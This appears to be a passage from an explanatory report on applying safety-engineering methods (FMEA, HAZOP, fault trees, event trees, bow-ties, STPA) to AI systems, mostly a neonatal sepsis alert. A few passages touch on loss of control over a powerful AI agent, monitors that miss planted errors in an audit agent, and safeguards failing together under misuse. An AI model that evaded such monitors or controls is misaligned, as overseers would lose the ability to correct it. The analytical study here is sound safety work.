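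The guide word "No" identifies a gap in the incoming data, which the three FMEA rows miss because they cover only cases where the model has a signal to work with. "More" identifies an overload of correct alarms. The FMEA row on ignored alarms lists false alarms as the cause, but raising the threshold in response would not help a doctor with five infected infants. "Late" separates a slow message from a poor score, which matters because retraining the model would not fix the hospital's paging system.

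"Reverse" is the most useful of the four guide words here. The sensor, the model and the screen all work, and the danger comes from what the doctor infers when no message appears. A longer FMEA would probably have included the loose sensor and the misdirected message, since both are failures of a part, but it could easily have missed this hazard.

HAZOP produces no rating, so the hospital would still have to decide which of the four to address first. VDA also warns that the method has a limited ability to detect risks from interactions between components, and that its success depends heavily on the moderator and the experts. The team found the doctor's false reassurance because it counted the doctor as part of the function. A team of software engineers might have examined only what appeared on the screen and missed it.

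Engineers have adapted the guide words for software and robots. One variant, SHARD, applies them to the flow of information between components. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses SHARD to analyse a robotic service that helps a person, including what the robot senses, decides and does.

### Three analyses of a radiotherapy planner

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) reports that FMEA and similar methods are still rare in ordinary AI development. Radiotherapy is an exception because its medical physicists already used FMEA. The Radiation Planning Assistant, a system from MD Anderson Cancer Center, outlines tumours and organs on a scan and plans the radiation dose. An early FMEA of the system covered one type of treatment and found 68 failure modes. A later one covered more of the system and found 290, of which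 126 were unique to automation.

In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) then looked for failures that the first two analyses had missed. Physicists, quality engineers and software developers, each using their own prompts, had four language models suggest failure modes. The models produced 190 suggestions. The team removed 67 duplicates and 44 that were meaningless or irrelevant, which left 79 new failure modes.

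Only three of the 79 had an RPN above 125, the threshold from an earlier study, and all three were about people:

- staff skip a quality check because they assume the system has done it (360);
- each member of staff assumes that a colleague is responsible (256);
- nobody has the job of checking the outlines (192).

Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible, although their own procedures guarded against them. They had not encountered most of the new failures in practice, so the study doesn't show how much harm the longer list would prevent. Still, two careful analyses of the same system, with hundreds of entries between them, had missed possible failures.

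The experts' scores also include a clear example of the RPN problem. Wrongly set permissions, which could let the wrong person approve a prescription, had a severity of 9 and an RPN of 90. Poorer outlines for some ethnic groups had a severity of 5 but a higher RPN of 105. On the Action Priority table, the permissions failure would be high priority and the poorer outlines medium. The failure to assign anyone to check the outlines, which ranked third by RPN, would also be medium.

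The language models were much better at suggesting failures than at scoring them. Their mean RPN for the 79 failures was 110, compared with 36 for the experts. The models gave far higher scores for severity and for the difficulty of detection. Part of the gap arose because the team kept the higher RPN when two people's models suggested the same failure with different scores. Even so, a hospital that relied on the models' scores would have to deal with many more failures rated as serious.

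### Recruitment, image generators and an audit agent

Analysts have also used these methods for unfair treatment, which is harder to define as a failure than a wrong radiation dose. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applied FMEA to the development of text-to-image models and scored the failures with RPNs. Its detection scale correctly runs from failures most likely to be detected to those least likely. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), an earlier study of safety engineering for machine learning, prints the scale in reverse, so a team following it would prioritize the failures it was most likely to catch.

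In *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026) used a different safety method, preliminary hazard analysis, which engineers can begin before a detailed design exists. They applied it to recruitment at a machinery company and a public university. They went through each step, person and decision with the organisations' staff, asking how unfairness could arise, then rated impact and likelihood in words.

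Broccia and colleagues found fairness hazards in up to 27% of the elements of a process. Staff agreed that the hazards were relevant and that most of the remedies, such as independent review and collective decisions, were suitable, but they expected practical obstacles. The study recorded these opinions but did not measure whether hiring became fairer. Its approach sensibly counts a difference in treatment as a hazard only if the difference is unjustified, which people who know the organisation have to judge.

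*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) applies FMEA to a language-model system that was already running. The system was an AI agent that helps auditors find debts a company has failed to record. The researchers ran it 220 times on 120 sets of artificial documents, some with planted errors, while automatic monitors recorded anything unusual. Fixed rules then sorted the findings by severity, sending 10,210 less serious ones to automatic tracking and 243 critical ones to people. This cut the number for human review by a factor of 43.

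The saving matters less than it seems, because the monitors couldn't tell documents with planted errors from clean ones. Faults in how the developers had connected the system's parts masked the planted errors. One monitor found a connection fault in every run, which would be valuable to a developer. But an auditor who read all 243 critical findings could have no confidence that the planted errors were among them, since severity scores only sort what a monitor has already found.

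### A proposal for industrial AI in Britain

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adapts several of these methods for factories. Chambers works for the science division of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, which funded the work but has not adopted it as policy. The paper's example is a driverless vehicle that carries materials around a factory and uses AI to steer and avoid people.

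For HAZOP, Chambers adds guide words for the ways AI goes wrong, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". For example, the vehicle might mistake a shiny floor for open space ("misinterpretation") or overestimate its ability to get past an obstacle ("overconfidence"). These words give engineers with no AI background something to look for. But because they describe faults in the AI, they may be less useful than "no" or "late" for finding problems elsewhere, such as a message sent to the wrong doctor.

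The FMECA table has the usual flaw of ranking a severe failure below a milder one. A deliberate attack on the vehicle's sensors has the highest severity, 10, but the lowest of the four RPNs, 160, while erratic or inefficient routes have a severity of 7 and an RPN of 168. The attack's low occurrence score of 2 is also hard to defend, because an attack becomes more frequent once someone finds that it works.

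Chambers also adapts layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the yearly frequency of a dangerous event by the probability that each safeguard fails. In one example, drift in the navigation AI causes an error once in ten years. The four safeguards are an AI anomaly detector, a remote operator, a second collision-avoidance system and an emergency stop button:

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.01\times0.1=10^{-6}\text{ collisions a year}$$

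The calculated result of $10^{-6}$ is ten times better than the target of $10^{-5}$. The calculation holds only if the safeguards fail independently, and Chambers warns that the anomaly detector may fail along with the main AI if they learned from similar data. The operator override and the stop button are also linked because both need a person to react. If the detector always failed with the main AI, and a person who missed the danger used neither the override nor the button, the result would be $0.1\times0.1\times0.01=10^{-4}$, ten times worse than the target.

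Chambers presents the approach as a first step that could help with simple AI systems. Because the worksheets are conceptual, they show only that engineers can fill in the adapted forms. A trial in a working factory would be needed to find out whether the forms prevent accidents.

### When every part works as specified

If the hospital keeps to the limit of three alarms a day, the sepsis alert will miss some infections even when it works as its designers intended. An FMEA team could list "model misses infection" as a failure mode, but it would find no broken part to repair.

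VDA recommends a separate analysis for such cases, based on the safety of the intended functionality standard (ISO 21448). Engineers wrote it for vehicles whose sensors or software can misjudge a scene without malfunctioning. The team defines what the system should do, then looks for situations in which normal operation would be unsafe. On the neonatal ward, one such situation might be an infected infant whose ventilator keeps oxygen saturation steady, hiding one of the alert's two signals. The method finds this situation only if somebody thinks of the ventilator, and VDA notes that it does not estimate risk quantitatively.

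### Failure modes nobody can list

An FMEA can cover only the functions and states that the team knows about. VDA excludes "undetected, unspecified or unmodelled states" from what the method can find, and a general-purpose AI model has many such states. The model's function is roughly to do what the user asks, so "gives a bad answer" is too broad a failure mode to score, and a list of specific bad answers would be endless.

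*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) presents a version of FMEA called AI-FMEA, which groups failures by source, such as data, models, tools, organisations and attackers. For systems of several AI agents, it adds communication failures and "emergent collective behavior". These categories are good reminders, but a team that enters "emergent behaviour" as a failure mode has recorded only that something unexpected might happen, which gives the team no basis for an occurrence or detection score.

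An analyst who looks for malfunctions may also miss misuse, because a model that writes working attack code for a criminal is performing its task well. FMEA works better for the safeguards around the model, because a refusal, a monitor or an access limit has a clear purpose it can fail to achieve. The analyst would still have to consider the safeguards together, since a successful attack may need several of them to fail at once. Barsalou notes that FMEA leaves out failures that result from several events occurring together.

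## Fault trees, event trees and bow-tie diagrams

Fault trees deal with the combinations of failures that FMEA leaves out. The analyst chooses one unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes, then to their causes, until reaching "basic events", which need no further explanation. Logic gates connect the levels. With an AND gate, the event above happens only if all the events below it happen, and with an OR gate, any one of them is enough.

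An event tree runs forwards from one initiating event to its possible outcomes. A bow-tie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree around a central event and marks the barriers on both sides.

### A fault tree for untreated sepsis

Suppose the top event is that an infant's sepsis goes untreated. A small fault tree, with invented probabilities for each infant who develops sepsis, could look like this:

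- Sepsis goes untreated (AND)
  - No alert reaches the clinicians (OR)
    - The model misses the case: 10%
    - The hospital's system fails to deliver the alert: 1%
  - The clinicians miss the case without an alert: 20%

The 10% figure is favorable to the model. In the simulation by van den Berg and colleagues, up to 53% of infections would have had no early warning.

The probability rule for an AND gate is

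$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)$$

where $P(B\mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ in the cases where $A$ has happened. If the two events are independent, so that neither makes the other more likely, the analyst can simply multiply their separate probabilities. For an OR gate with independent causes, it is easiest to calculate the chance that nothing goes wrong and subtract it from 1:

$$P(A\text{ or }B)=1-(1-P(A))(1-P(B))$$

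The chance that no alert arrives is therefore $1-0.9\times0.99=0.109$. If clinicians miss sepsis independently of whether an alert arrives, the chance that sepsis goes untreated is $0.109\times0.2=0.0218$, or about 2.2%. Without any alert it would be 20%, assuming the clinicians were equally watchful.

A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event. This tree has two. In the first, the model and the clinicians both miss the case (a probability of 2%). In the second, the delivery fails and the clinicians miss the case (0.2%). Analysts usually add the probabilities of the cut sets, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). Here the sum is 2.2%, a very slight overestimate because it counts twice the few cases in which all three things go wrong.

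A cut set with only one event is a weak point, because that event alone can cause the top event. The sepsis tree has no such cut set, but only because clinicians check the infants themselves. If they stopped, a miss by the model would be enough to cause the top event.

NASA also warns that a fault tree covers only the causes its analyst considered realistic. The tree above assumes that clinicians act on every alert they receive, and checking its arithmetic would not reveal the missing branch. If clinicians ignored 5% of delivered alerts and then had the usual 20% chance of missing the case, the result would rise from 2.2% to 3.1%.

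Each tree also has a single top event, so the hospital would need another tree for false alarms. *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)*, a guide from the Australian research agency CSIRO, lists this limit among the method's drawbacks, along with poor scaling to large systems and difficulty handling time. Timing matters a great deal in sepsis, but an ordinary fault tree records only whether an event happened, so the hospital has to turn late treatment into a yes-or-no event, such as "no antibiotics within six hours of the first signs".

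### When failures share a cause

The 2.2% depends on an assumption that is probably false. An infant with unusually mild signs is hard for the model to detect, and the same infant is hard for a doctor to detect. Suppose clinicians miss half of the cases that the model misses, and still miss 20% of those where only the delivery failed. The calculation becomes

$$0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.01\times0.2=0.0518$$

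or about 5.2%, more than twice the earlier result. If clinicians missed every case that the model missed, it would be 10.2%.

Testing the model and the clinicians separately would not reveal the problem. Clinicians who miss 50% of the cases that the model misses and about 17% of the others still miss 20% overall, the same figure as in the original tree. The hospital would have to check how many of the infants missed by the model had been noticed by clinicians.

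A common-cause failure is a dependent failure in which one fault disables several safeguards. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives the example of a pump and its backup that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly.

Around 1969, estimates in the American nuclear industry differed widely on how often a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail when needed. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that General Electric put the chance below one in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the government's safety advisers, estimated about one in a thousand. Epler had allowed for common causes of failure, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect, and a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. There is good reason to distrust a figure as small as General Electric's, because multiplying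 a few small probabilities quickly produces one.

Dependence also affects the hospital's choice of remedy. The table recalculates the top event for three possible improvements.

| Change | Independent misses | Shared mild signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% | 5.2% |
| The system delivers every alert | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| The model misses half as many cases | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Clinicians miss half as many cases | 1.1% | 2.6% |

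Better message delivery comes last in both columns, so the hospital can rank it last without knowing how strong the dependence is. The figures for a better model are less certain because they assume that retraining helps equally with easy and difficult infants. If the additional infants it caught were all ones the clinicians would have noticed anyway, the model's miss rate would halve but the share of infants left untreated would stay at 5.2%.

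This is also a problem for a rule of thumb in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, which includes a fault tree for wrong treatment. The paper treats AND gates as safety features, because several things must go wrong together, and recommends starting quality checks at the OR gates. In the sepsis tree, the team would then start with the model and the messaging system, but the dependence is between the inputs to the AND gate. That gate is a safety feature only to the extent that its inputs don't fail together.

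### Following events forwards

An event tree for the same ward would start with an infant developing sepsis. The analyst then asks a series of yes-or-no questions in the order in which the safeguards operate: does the model raise an alert, does the alert arrive, and do the clinicians notice the infection without it? For 1,000 infants with sepsis, the five paths are:

| Model | Delivery | Clinicians without an alert | Independent misses | Shared mild signs |
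|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises an alert | Works | – | 891 | 891 |
| Raises an alert | Fails | Notice | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Raises an alert | Fails | Miss | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Misses | – | Notice | 80 | 50 |
| Misses | – | Miss | 20 | 50 |

The untreated infants are in the third and fifth rows, and their totals match those from the fault tree. But the event tree makes dependence harder to overlook. Each of its probabilities is conditional on everything earlier in the path, so the analyst has to estimate how often clinicians notice an infection *that the model has missed*. With a fault tree, the analyst can easily multiply by the clinicians' overall miss rate instead.

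An event tree can also continue past the top event. The hospital could add a question about whether the next scheduled examination detects the infection, which would separate short delays from long ones. But each extra question can double the number of paths, and the analyst still has to think of the questions.

Analysts often use event trees and fault trees together. The event tree lays out the sequence of events, and a fault tree supplies the probability for any complicated branch, such as the failure of the messaging system. NASA reports that a full assessment of the Space Shuttle can involve tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

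### Barriers on a bow-tie

In a bow-tie for the sepsis alert, the central event might be that an infant has sepsis and no alert reaches the clinicians. The left side shows the causes and the barriers that should stop them:

| Cause | Preventive barrier |
|---|---|
| The model scores the infant too low | Regular comparison of scores with confirmed infections |
| A sensor has come off | A separate warning when the signal stops |
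| The message goes to a doctor who has gone home | A repeat to another doctor if nobody responds |

The right side shows the consequences, from a short delay to the infant's death, and the barriers that could still limit the harm. These barriers include scheduled examinations and a nurse who can order a blood culture without waiting for the alert. A bow-tie requires no probabilities, and its main advantage is that a hospital manager can read it in a few minutes and ask who is responsible for each barrier.

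The weakness of a bow-tie diagram is that every barrier looks equally reliable. Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie whose central event is that people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. The barriers on the right, which should limit the damage afterwards, include human oversight and internationally coordinated shutdown. But if people have already lost control, human oversight has probably failed too, so it can hardly count as an independent barrier. The same question applies on the neonatal ward, where a scheduled examination may not help an infant whose signs are too mild for either the model or the doctor to detect.

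### The Reactor Safety Study

Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1962 for the American missile programme. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), their first large-scale application, together with event trees, was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The commission's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had started the study to find out how likely a major reactor accident was and how much harm it would do.

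Earlier attempts to estimate the probability had failed. Bartel describes one from 1953, when General Electric's statistics director at a weapons reactor site proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. Eight months later, the company concluded that it couldn't produce realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, and its statisticians and reactor engineers did not know each other's fields.

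According to Wellock, by 1972 Norman Rasmussen of MIT could propose a study based on more powerful computers, fault trees and a growing body of operating data. The Atomic Energy Commission provided nearly 60 experts and several million dollars. The study's main innovation was to combine fault trees and event trees in one method, as analysts still do.

The draft estimated the chance of a major accident at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, when officials had expected about one in a million. Small coolant leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed most to the risk, more than the large ruptures that reactor designers had concentrated on.

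A review group praised the method in 1978 but found that the study had understated its uncertainties and dealt poorly with fires, earthquakes and human error. The NRC withdrew its support for the executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, a small loss of coolant, made worse by operators' mistakes, partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had singled out this kind of accident, although the reviewers had good reason to doubt its probabilities.

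AI developers today have the same diagrams as Rasmussen and far better computers, but much less relevant operating data. Pumps are fairly similar across power plants and remain so for years. When a hospital retrains its sepsis model, it has in effect installed a new component, and the old model's failure records may no longer apply.

### Khlaaf's objection

A more basic criticism is that failure records of this kind make no sense for AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, argues that hardware safety methods, including FMEA and fault trees, are unsuitable for AI systems.

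Radiation or wear can break a hardware component at an unpredictable moment, and engineers can measure how often this happens across many identical components. Software doesn't wear out, and its faults are systematic, which means that they come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. Engineers can remove them only by changing the design or whatever else produced them. On this argument, a random failure rate is the wrong measure for software, and looking for one distracts from the design problems that cause the failures.

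Khlaaf considers AI models harder to analyze than ordinary software, because their design determines how they learn but not what they learn. She adds that focusing on component failures misses harm that emerges from the system as a whole. She recommends broader system safety methods, and wants developers to define the conditions a system is meant to operate in before anyone assesses its risks.

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes basic events as occurring randomly and illustrates this with a drone that crashes into a person. The possible causes are a damaged rotor, with a probability of 0.7, a miscalculation, with 0.2, and lost messages, with 0.5. If the causes are independent, the OR rule gives a crash probability of $1-0.3\times0.8\times0.5=0.88$. But a miscalculation differs from a damaged rotor because it can depend consistently on flight conditions. The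 drone may calculate correctly on every ordinary flight and wrongly every time it meets a particular gust of wind.

The sepsis model behaves the same way. Given the same heart rate and oxygen readings, it will produce the same score every time. Suppose the hospital tried to reduce missed cases by running a second copy of the model on another computer. An analyst who treated the copies as independent would calculate a 1% chance that both miss a case, down from 10% for one copy. The actual chance would still be 10%, because the second copy would miss the same infants. The second computer would help only if the first one broke down.

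### What a probability can mean for software

Nuclear engineers faced this problem when they replaced older control equipment with digital systems. In 2008, the NRC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to bring together experts to discuss whether software belongs in a probabilistic assessment. NRC's *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* records their conclusion that software failure is "basically a deterministic process". But they agreed to describe it with probabilities, because nobody knows all the conditions that determine when it will fail.

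On this view, the uncertainty is about which inputs will arrive. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) similarly attributes a model's wrong outputs to insufficiencies that certain inputs reveal. The 10% in the sepsis tree is then the share of infected infants whose signs the model can't recognise. This figure is meaningful, but it depends on both the model and the ward's patients, so it can change as the patients change.

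The analyst must also decide what counts as one chance to fail. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) measures the probability of misclassification per input. For an object-detecting camera, it counts only the frame in which an object first appears, so that it can treat the inputs as independent. The sepsis model produces a new score every minute, but the 360 scores it produces in six hours for an infant with mild signs aren't independent, so the sensible unit is one infection.

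This addresses the objection that a probability for software is meaningless, but not the objection that such probabilities are hard to obtain. The NRC acknowledged in 2013 that there was no consensus method for quantifying the reliability of digital systems. As a precaution, it also assumed that identical software in backup channels would fail at the same time. The same assumption is right for the second copy of the sepsis model.

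### Trees without failure rates

Another reply to Khlaaf is that a fault tree doesn't need numbers. *JFTA-Bench* (2026) notes that Bell Laboratories introduced the method as a qualitative design aid, and NASA considers the qualitative results as important as the quantitative ones. CSIRO recommends fault trees for tracing how small ethical failures in an AI system lead to larger ones, and it doesn't ask for failure rates.

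Even without its percentages, the sepsis tree would show that sepsis goes untreated only if the clinicians miss the infection too, so the design relies on their independence from the alert. A team could protect that independence by having a nurse examine infants on a fixed schedule, whatever the alert shows. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows how minimal cut sets can also help explain why something has gone wrong. After an infant's death, investigators could check which of the tree's two combinations of failures had occurred.

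Khlaaf's objection is strongest against the 2.2% figure. The calculation treated the model's misses and the clinicians' misses as unrelated, but both came from the same mild signs, so the result was too low by more than half. Her objection is weaker against the diagram, which put the two misses side by side and so let readers ask whether they were related. But she is right that a tree does little to uncover design faults. The analysis stops at the basic event "The model misses the case", so the tree doesn't show that the training records contained infected infants marked as healthy. An analyst could extend the branch, but would need another method to find out what to add.

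### A failure budget for a machine-learnt part

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) presents a fault tree for an emergency braking system that uses a camera and a machine-learnt model. Its use of probabilities avoids part of the problem. The top event is a malfunction of the proximity alert. One basic event covers random hardware failures, and another covers malfunctions of the model. The paper states that the second represents insufficient performance rather than random failure, the distinction Khlaaf wants engineers to make.

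The probabilities in this tree are budgets that the analyst sets by starting with the highest acceptable probability for the top event and working down to how often each component may fail. Khlaaf herself accepts a similar use of fault trees in control and instrumentation systems, where engineers use them to set how reliable a safety function must be.

The sepsis tree can work in the same direction. Suppose the hospital accepts that at most 1% of infants with sepsis will go untreated, and the figures for delivery and clinicians stay as they were. If the model and clinicians miss cases independently, the model can miss about 4% of cases without exceeding that limit. If clinicians miss half of the cases the model misses, it can miss only 1.6%. In that second situation, a developer could meet the 4% target and the hospital would still exceed its limit.

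With a budget, analysts therefore don't need a failure rate in advance, but they still have to consider whether failures are dependent. They also have to show that the model meets its budget in the conditions where people will use it. The braking example makes this easier by assuming that the camera works, is calibrated and firmly mounted, and transmits the scene faithfully. In practice, a badly aligned camera could give the model poor images, and the model's error rate on good images would then be a poor guide to its performance. Analysts can use random sampling (Monte Carlo simulation) to carry ranges through a tree instead of single figures, or use a Bayesian network to represent dependence in more detail. Both methods still need evidence about how the failures are related.

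### Trees for general-purpose models

For general-purpose AI, even the logic of a tree can be hard to settle. Touzet and colleagues sketch a fault tree for an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election, with four branches: AI produces convincing fake media, human oversight fails to detect it, AI targets persuadable voters, and a platform's algorithms amplify the content. They put an AND after the first branch and ORs between the others, but don't show how to group them. Depending on the grouping, amplification alone could be enough to destabilise an election, or it could matter only if AI has also produced convincing fakes. The two interpretations have different minimal cut sets, so a government would choose different safeguards depending on which it used.

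Touzet and colleagues' event tree for cyberattacks is clearer. It starts when a developer releases, without sufficient safeguards, a model that can create convincing phishing schemes. It then branches on whether someone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure. The tree includes the steps between a capability and its harm that a capability threshold leaves out, and a developer can use it to check which defences exist at each step.

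Assigning probabilities to those branches would be much harder than for the sepsis tree, because attackers learn from failed attempts and the event tree would need a new set of branches for every attempt. Neither fault trees nor event trees can easily represent this kind of feedback, including clinicians' growing trust in the sepsis alert.

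## System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from feedback, which fault trees and event trees can't easily represent. It is based on STAMP, an accident model that Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, described in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). STAMP treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when people, software and organisations fail to keep a system's behaviour within safe limits. A broken part can cause this failure, but so can an interaction among parts that all work as designed.

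*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost even though its legs, sensors and software all behaved as specified. The software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected but missing from the software requirements, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

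Leveson and Thomas argue that older methods tend to miss such accidents because they assume that parts behave the same way alone as together. The sepsis fault tree, for example, gave clinicians a 20% chance of missing an infection without an alert, on the assumption that having alerts would not change how closely they watched the infants.

Examining feedback can also lead to a different remedy. At the University of Graz, the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although identical pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel when an aircraft stops, so they braked harder and longer than necessary. Leveson and Thomas recommend changing the software to give pilots that signal, rather than buying stronger pedals or retraining the pilots.

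### Losses, hazards and boundaries

The analyst first identifies what stakeholders value and restates each value as a loss. For the sepsis alert, the losses range from an infant's death to damage to a doctor's reputation. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in a worst-case environment.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to list no more than about ten hazards and to describe them without naming their causes. For example, an aircraft coming too close to an object on the ground is a hazard, and brake failure is one possible cause. An analyst who starts with brake failure may overlook causes involving the pilot or the runway.

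The analyst also has to draw a boundary around the parts of the system that its designers or operators can control. Engineers at a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind, but they can control the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. On a neonatal ward, nobody can prevent every infection, but the hospital can influence how long an infected infant goes without treatment.

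Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries for the sepsis alert and looked for hazards within each:

| Boundary | Examples of hazards |
|---|---|
| Collecting and processing data | Infants have the wrong labels; the data contain traces of doctors' own suspicions |
| Developing and evaluating the model | The model performs too poorly; nobody can interpret its output |
| Using the alert on the ward | The doctor misunderstands the alert, wrongly prescribes antibiotics, or diagnoses sepsis too late |

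An easily overlooked hazard is that patient data can contain traces of doctors' suspicions. For example, if doctors give extra oxygen to infants they are worried about, the oxygen readings change, and a model trained on those readings could learn to recognise the doctors' response instead of the infection. It would do well on past records but might give no warning until the doctors were already worried.

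Some of the hazards in the table are causes by Leveson and Thomas's standard. "The doctor misunderstands the alert" describes one person's mistake. "An infant with sepsis is not receiving treatment" would be a better hazard, because it leaves open whether the problem lies with the doctor, the model or the laboratory. The analyst can also reverse it to get the safety constraint that an infant with sepsis must receive treatment within a set time. Another constraint is that if treatment is delayed, staff must discover the delay in time to limit the harm.

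### The control structure

The analyst next draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. It issues control actions to whatever it controls and receives feedback in return. It chooses these actions using a process model, which represents the current situation, and a control algorithm, which is the rule for deciding what to do. For a person, these are roughly their beliefs and the way they make decisions.

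In Rismani and colleagues' diagram of the ward, the doctor is at the top if using the alert is optional. The doctor's two control actions are to order a blood culture from the laboratory and to diagnose and treat the infant. The alert is feedback that may change the doctor's understanding of the infant's condition.

In the diagram, control actions point downwards and feedback points upwards. This layout can expose problems before any further analysis. For example, a controller may lack the information it needs to act safely, or two controllers may be able to give conflicting instructions. A downward arrow only means that a controller can give an instruction, so the analyst still has to consider that the instruction may never arrive or that the recipient may ignore it.

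### When advice becomes an instruction

If the hospital requires doctors to use the alert, Rismani and colleagues move the alert above the doctor in the diagram, and the alarm becomes a control action.

If following the alert is optional, a doctor who doubts an alarm can examine the infant and wait. If doctors must follow it, they may have to order a test or prescribe antibiotics even when they recognise a false alarm. A clearer explanation of the risk score would help a doctor who has misunderstood the alarm, but one who already knows it is wrong needs permission to overrule it.

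The alert uses only heart rate and oxygen saturation, so it also lacks information that a controller in its position should have. A doctor may know that an infant's heart rate has risen for another reason, such as a recent operation, but the alert cannot take this into account.

Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results, because a later step also covers problems with feedback. This is true of a missing alarm, which an analyst would find either way, but less true of a false alarm that a doctor has to obey. An analyst who treats the false alarm as feedback will look for ways it could mislead the doctor, even though the doctor is acting on it because they have to and has not been misled.

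The alert can come to control doctors' decisions even if the hospital has no rule requiring them to follow it. Rismani and colleagues note that the control hierarchy can shift with patterns of use. Doctors might follow every alert because they would have to explain themselves if they ignored one and the infant died. A hospital could check for this by counting how often doctors overrule the alert.

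### Unsafe control actions

The analyst then identifies when each control action could lead to a hazard. A control action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not provide it, provides it when doing so is dangerous, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. The table adapts examples from the sepsis study in which the alert acts as a controller.

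| Type | The alert warns the doctor | The doctor orders a blood culture |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No alarm for an infant at high risk | No test for an infant with sepsis |
| Provided when unsafe | An alarm for a healthy infant, or so many alarms that staff stop responding | A needless test |
| Wrong time or order | The alarm comes too late for early treatment | The doctor orders the test hours after the first signs |
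| Wrong duration | The alarm stops before anyone has noticed it | Not applicable, because an order has no duration |

Each entry also needs a context, since ordering a blood culture is not unsafe in itself. A full entry might be: "The doctor does not order a blood culture when an infant has sepsis, so the infant goes without treatment." The context must be the infant's actual condition. The doctor's mistaken belief that the infant is healthy is a possible cause, which the analyst deals with in the next step.

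Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete, but that completeness covers only the control actions in the diagram. If the analyst has left out a nurse who can mute the alarm, even careful use of the four types will not reveal that muting it could be unsafe.

The analyst also lists unsafe actions that existing safeguards might catch. Because STPA considers the worst case, the list includes a missing alarm even though doctors also examine the infants. A fault tree analysis would instead lower the estimated probability of harm to account for those examinations. STPA therefore doesn't rely on safeguards that may not work, but its results don't show how much protection those safeguards provide.

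### Loss scenarios and requirements

In the last step, the analyst works out why an unsafe control action might happen. The controller may have failed, followed a bad rule, received an unsafe instruction from another controller or had a mistaken picture of the situation. The analyst also considers cases in which the controller acted correctly but the action did not take effect. Rismani and colleagues report their scenarios mostly in broad groups, such as missing feedback and mistaken mental models. The table gives specific examples for an infant with sepsis who does not get a blood culture in time, starting with two that also came up in the HAZOP.

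| What goes wrong | Loss scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A sensor has come off, but the screen looks the same as it does for a low score | The screen must show when the alert has no signal |
| The doctor's picture of the situation | The doctor takes the lack of an alarm as a sign of health | Staff must examine infants on a fixed schedule, whatever the alert shows |
| The rule for deciding | The ward's protocol calls for a test only after an alarm | The protocol must allow a test based on the infant's signs alone |
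| Carrying out the action | The doctor orders a test, but the laboratory never receives the order | The system must warn the ward if the laboratory does not confirm an order |

The requirements in the last column follow Leveson and Thomas's approach. Rismani and colleagues explain how requirements come from loss scenarios, but their guideline does not cover developing them. This is a significant omission for a hospital, because the requirements are the part of the analysis that staff and developers can act on.

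An analyst who finds that feedback is missing also has to explain why. If the alarm did not sound because the model gave a low score, the analyst next asks why the score was low. In one scenario in the study, developers chose settings for the best overall accuracy at the expense of early detection. In another, they made design decisions without timely advice from clinicians. The sepsis fault tree stopped at "The model misses the case", while STPA also examines the people who built the model and the information they lacked.

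Building loss scenarios takes more imagination than finding unsafe control actions, which fall into four fixed types. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2024), by John Thomas, a co-author of the *STPA Handbook*, presents a newer way to build scenarios, developed over eight years of testing.

### Three case studies

Rismani and colleagues wanted to find out how well STPA works for different kinds of AI. They chose three systems with different models and different roles for people, and drew three control diagrams for each. The developers also had to be willing to share information, which made the researchers' task easier than an outside auditor's would be.

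| System | Role of people | Sources of information | Parts of the process analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
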